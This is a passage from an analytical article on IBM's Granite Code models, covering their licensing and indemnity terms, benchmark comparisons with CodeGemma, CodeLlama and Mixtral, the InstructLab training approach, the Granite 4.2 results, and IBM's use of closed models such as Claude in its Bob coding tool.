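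IBM's treatment of other companies' models fits this reply. In its document-conversion service, IBM indemnifies customers without a cap for its own model and up to a cap for some third-party models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron. The Orchestrate licence covers third-party models only when customers use them to analyse, summarise, classify or extract information from their content, which would exclude writing new code. IBM may be more confident about data it collected itself, but it also has a commercial reason to make its own models more attractive.

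Even on the favourable reading, IBM's confidence comes from its private knowledge of the data. It could make the same promise without publishing anything, as closed vendors do. Publication can also raise the risk of a suit, since a programmer who sees GitHub Code Clean among Granite's sources knows where to start looking for their own code. The more convincing part of IBM's reply is that customers may want all three at once, and a closed vendor's indemnity does not come with weights they can keep.

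That combination is most useful when a service ends. Under the British contract, IBM can normally withdraw a cloud service on 12 months' notice, and it has already withdrawn one older Granite model, granite-13b-instruct-v2, from the version of watsonx.ai that customers install themselves. If IBM withdraws Granite Code too, the bank can download the weights and keep its assistant running, but it would bear the legal risk of any new code itself.

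## How Granite compares with open rivals and closed models

Puri accepted that an open licence can't make up for poor performance. He told RedMonk that he was confident in Granite Code because IBM had already built products on the models. He also said the technical paper made "truly honest comparisons" on about 19 benchmarks, though he noted that he had helped build the models.

The paper lists 19 benchmarks, but they overlap. At least five use altered versions of exercises from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, so a model that is good at those exercises gets credit for it several times.

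### The 2024 results

The paper's headline figure comes from HumanEvalPack, which extends the HumanEval exercises to six languages: Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C++ and Rust. A model has to write a function, repair a faulty one and explain a working one. It then has to rebuild the working function from its explanation, so that the explanation can be checked. The score is the percentage of exercises the model gets right on its first attempt.

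Mishra and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter Granite base model averaged 33.2%. Its closest rival, from Google's open-weight CodeGemma family, averaged 21.3%. (They call the rival CodeGemma-8B in the text and CodeGemma-7B in the tables.) The scores for the instruct versions, also in the tables, are much closer.

| HumanEvalPack task | Granite 8B, base | CodeGemma 7B, base | Granite 8B, instruct | CodeGemma 7B, instruct |
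|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 43.5% | 41.5% | 49.6% | 41.6% |
| Explaining code | 26.4% | 12.4% | 40.9% | 38.4% |
| Fixing code | 29.6% | 10.1% | 40.4% | 45.8% |
| Average | 33.2% | 21.3% | 43.6% | 41.9% |

Almost all of the base model's lead comes from explaining and fixing code. The overall lead shrinks to less than two points between the instruct versions, and CodeGemma is better at fixing bugs. The smaller lead is more relevant to a company that wants a coding assistant, since it would normally start from an instruct model. Mishra and colleagues write that their 8B and 20B instruct models were the best at fixing code among models under 34 billion parameters. Their own table contradicts this, since the two Granite models scored 40.4% and 41.1% and CodeGemma scored 45.8%.

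IBM built the largest Granite Code model, which has 34 billion parameters, from a partly trained version of the 20B model. The team duplicated the 20B model's 52 layers, removed the last eight from the original and the first eight from the duplicate, and joined the two into an 88-layer model, which they trained further. Its base version averaged 37.6% across the three tasks, compared with 26.7% for Meta's CodeLlama-34B, and nearly matched CodeLlama-70B, which is twice its size.

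Larger general-purpose models did better than Granite once developers had trained them to follow instructions. Granite's 34B instruct model averaged 49.0%, compared with 54.4% for Meta's Llama-3-70B and 59.2% for Mixtral-8x22B, from the French company Mistral. Mixtral also came under Apache 2.0, but it needs about four times as much memory as Granite's 34B model. So in May 2024, a company that wanted that licence and could afford the hardware already had a stronger open model.

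Granite also lost some comparisons with models of similar size. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the 8B base model solved 42.2% and CodeGemma-7B solved 53.0%. Mishra and colleagues report both scores, but they mention only Granite's wins over two Code Llama models when they discuss the mid-sized models. They acknowledge more openly that Granite lost to CodeGemma on CRUXEval, which asks a model to predict a function's inputs or outputs, and on ReCode, which tests whether a model can still solve a problem after small changes to it.

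Puri's word "honest" describes the tables better than the accompanying text. The team reports that it tested rival models with the same scripts it used for its own, although it took some of the code-translation scores from a public leaderboard. It also flags a suspiciously low Python score for Llama-3-70B's base version, which it could not improve despite many attempts.

Mishra and colleagues include no closed models in their tables and claim leading performance only among open-source code models. Puri told RedMonk that Granite was among the best-performing models, but that claim should also be limited to open-source code models. A company can't use these results to judge whether Granite could replace a closed assistant it already pays for.

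Granite's benchmark scores help to test Puri's view, reported by ITPro, that the 8B model would suit many enterprises. The 8B base model scored 76.6% on filling in a missing line of code, which is roughly what autocomplete does in an editor, and the 20B and 34B models did no better. Larger models were better at calling functions and tools, where accuracy rose from about 26% for the 3B base model to 57% for the 34B one. The 34B instruct model also scored about ten points higher than the 8B at fixing bugs. The 8B was therefore a sensible choice for autocomplete but a weaker one for agents, which use tools to carry out a task in many steps.

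The models also had short context windows, which limited how much text they could process at once. The window was 2,048 tokens for the 3B model, 4,096 for the 8B and 8,192 for the two largest. At about ten tokens a line, the 8B could handle roughly 400 lines, including the request and its own answer, so many source files would not fit. IBM later released versions of the 3B and 8B models with 128,000-token windows. IBM reports that a 3B model from Granite 4.0, the 2025 generation, can work with a window of that length in four gigabytes of memory.

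### Why Puri expected small models to compete

Hicks conceded to RedMonk that small models would never match a trillion-parameter model "out of the box". He thought this wouldn't matter if companies could train the small ones for their own uses. Puri saw the real value in a company's own data. He added that every company has experts in its own business, but most lack people who can train a model.

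Puri contrasted InstructLab, which IBM and Red Hat had just launched, with what he called the "blender approach", in which developers pour millions of files into a model, press the button and hope. He said people learn differently. A student takes a course on algorithms and data structures before learning Python, and a parent corrects a child with a few examples.

With InstructLab, an expert who sees the model fail writes perhaps five examples of the right answer. The software uses a larger model to generate many similar examples, then trains the small model on them. If an insurance company's model kept confusing two codes in the claims system, an employee who knows the codes could write the examples without knowing anything about machine learning. The company could keep the trained model private or contribute the examples to a public collection. Hicks said that Red Hat and IBM would pay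 for the computing needed to build contributions into a shared model.

Neither man gave RedMonk any test results for the method. The argument is convincing for facts and conventions that exist only inside a company, since no public model could have learned the insurer's codes. It is less convincing for work such as planning a change across a dozen files, which a model would not learn from five examples about claims codes.

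Private data doesn't clearly favour small open models, because a company can give a closed model the relevant documents along with its question. Puri's argument works best for companies that won't send their data to an outside service, or that ask so many questions that a large model becomes too expensive.

IBM still relies heavily on large volumes of training data. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* partly credits the latest models' coding gains to a trillion tokens of synthetic code, which is closer to Puri's blender than to five examples. The later training is more like his curriculum. The models first train on general skills such as mathematics, coding and tool use, with rewards for good answers, and the two larger ones then move on to software engineering and terminal work.

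### Granite 4.2 and its missing rivals

IBM released Granite 4.2 on 25 August 2026 (van Weelie, 2026, *IBM releases Granite 4.2*). The language models have 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters and are licensed under Apache 2.0. They can reason step by step before answering, and IBM Research presents them as a basis for agents that navigate a codebase and carry out long tasks. IBM released small speech models at the same time, including one that was trained on restricted-use data and is for non-commercial use only.

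The benchmarks have changed accordingly. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs reported in open-source projects. IBM reports 47.67% for the 8B model and 57.00% for the 30B. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, the two scored 20.56% and 29.24%. IBM lists no score for the 3B model on either test.

These tasks are much harder than writing a single function, so Granite has improved a lot since 2024. But the 30B model still failed about 70% of the terminal tasks. A developer could give it well-defined repairs and check the results, but could not rely on it to finish long jobs alone.

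Granite 4.2 is difficult to rank against other models because IBM's table compares its three sizes only with one another. Van Weelie notes that the model cards have no table of competitors either. In 2024 Puri presented broad comparisons as one of the release's strengths, but IBM has not offered the same for its current models. It provided a little more for Granite 4.0, reporting that the largest version beat every open model except Meta's much bigger Llama 4 Maverick on IFEval, which tests instruction following rather than coding.

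Comparisons matter more now that Google and Meta also use Apache 2.0 for some of their models. Meta's Muse Glimmer is the same size as the largest Granite 4.2 model. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, estimates that China is about six months ahead in open-weight models, according to EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026), which cites an interview with the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

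### The models IBM uses for its own coding tool

IBM's product decisions are better evidence of the gap with closed models than its benchmark tables. In 2024 its Watsonx Code Assistant tools ran on the same base models it had published. IBM (2026) announced the general release of their successor, Bob, in April and said that Bob uses Anthropic's Claude, Mistral's open models, Granite and some specialised fine-tuned models.

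Bob chooses a model for each task by accuracy, performance and cost. It sends simple completions to lighter models and complex tasks to more capable ones. IBM does not publish each model's share of the work, but it describes Granite as a small language model and Claude as a frontier one, so Bob probably sends much of the difficult work to Claude. IBM (2026) argued in July, when it added a tool for tracking Bob's cost and quality, that developers who choose models by hand get inconsistent results and unpredictable spending.

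Bob began with 100 developers inside IBM in June 2025, and more than 80,000 employees were using it by April 2026. In an IBM survey, users estimated an average productivity gain of 45%. That figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't measure Granite's contribution separately.

IBM has moved closer to closed vendors elsewhere too. On 13 August 2026, twelve days before it released Granite 4.2, IBM (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI. It is adding GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to the platform its consultants use with clients, and plans to have thousands of staff certified on OpenAI's products. Just before the announcement, IBM made a $240 million agreement with Together AI to run open-source models on IBM's cloud, according to Constellation Research's *IBM, OpenAI forge AI consulting, delivery pact*. IBM is selling both kinds of model, so it can profit whichever a customer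 prefers.

IBM's executives describe this mix as deliberate. When Granite 4.0 came out, Kate Soule, who leads technical product management for IBM's AI models, said that some complex reasoning tasks would always "need much bigger models" and that IBM was concentrating on "bread-and-butter enterprise skills". In May 2026 Krishna said that the leading models keep overtaking one another and must become interchangeable, according to SiliconANGLE's *Arvind Krishna AMA at IBM Think 2026* (2026). He sees value moving to the platform that connects and governs them. This is quite different from the approach Puri described in 2024, in which a company builds its private model on one open base.

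Puri's later remarks deal with agents more than with open models. Nicoud and Brodsky's *Beyond code* (2025), an article on IBM's website about the company's alliance with Anthropic, quotes him as saying that agents "must be governed with the same rigor as any mission-critical system". The rise of agents was also the theme of an April 2025 podcast interview, according to the notes to its replay a year later, Making Data Simple's *Ruchir Puri, IBM Chief Scientist, on the Death of Prompt Engineering* (2026). His appearance in the Anthropic article doesn't contradict his 2024 remarks, because he had argued about which models deserve to be called open and never said that companies should use only those.

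### Hard tasks, cheap tokens and private code

Closed models may be better at the hardest coding work. IBM has its own models and researchers and a commercial reason to use them, yet it pays Anthropic for access to Claude. Soule's comment about complex reasoning also suggests this. The evidence is indirect, since IBM may also want well-known brands in its product, but a company is unlikely to pay a rival for work its own model does equally well.

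Krishna said in October 2026 that open-weight models were about 90% as good as the leading closed ones, at 10% to 25% of the price per token, according to *Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %*, on the French site Developpez.com. He expects open-weight models to process 80% of all tokens within three to five years. He also wrote in *IBM CEO*, a 2026 opinion piece for Fortune, that running AI now costs more than training it.

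If a company spending $100,000 a month on a closed model moved 80% of its tokens to an open one, it would pay $8,000 to $20,000 for the open model at Krishna's prices and $20,000 for the remaining closed use. Its total bill would fall to between $28,000 and $40,000, and at least half of that would still go to the closed vendor. Closed vendors could therefore keep most of the revenue even if Krishna's forecast is right.

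The saving also depends on the open model needing no more tokens per task. A model at a quarter of the price saves nothing if it needs four attempts, and a developer has to spend time checking the failures. The 90% figure may hide this problem, because a model can do well on average and still fail on most of the hardest tasks. Krishna also has a commercial interest in the forecast, because IBM sells cloud services and software for running open models.

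Others in the industry expect open models to spread for similar reasons. Thomas Dohmke, a former GitHub chief executive now at the developer-tools company Entire, predicts that open models will be used more widely as quality improves and costs fall, according to Business Standard's *Open source models to become more prevalent going forward* (2026). Soule sees the same pressure among IBM's customers, who often build a trial version on a very large model and then find it too slow or expensive for everyday use.

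Some companies care less about price than about where their code is sent. IBM launched Bob in April 2026 only as an online service, with a version for customers' own machines planned for later. A defence contractor such as Lockheed Martin, which IBM had given early access to Granite 4.0, may have code it cannot send to anyone else's servers. It could download Granite and run it on its own secure servers, but it would have to do without Claude on difficult tasks.
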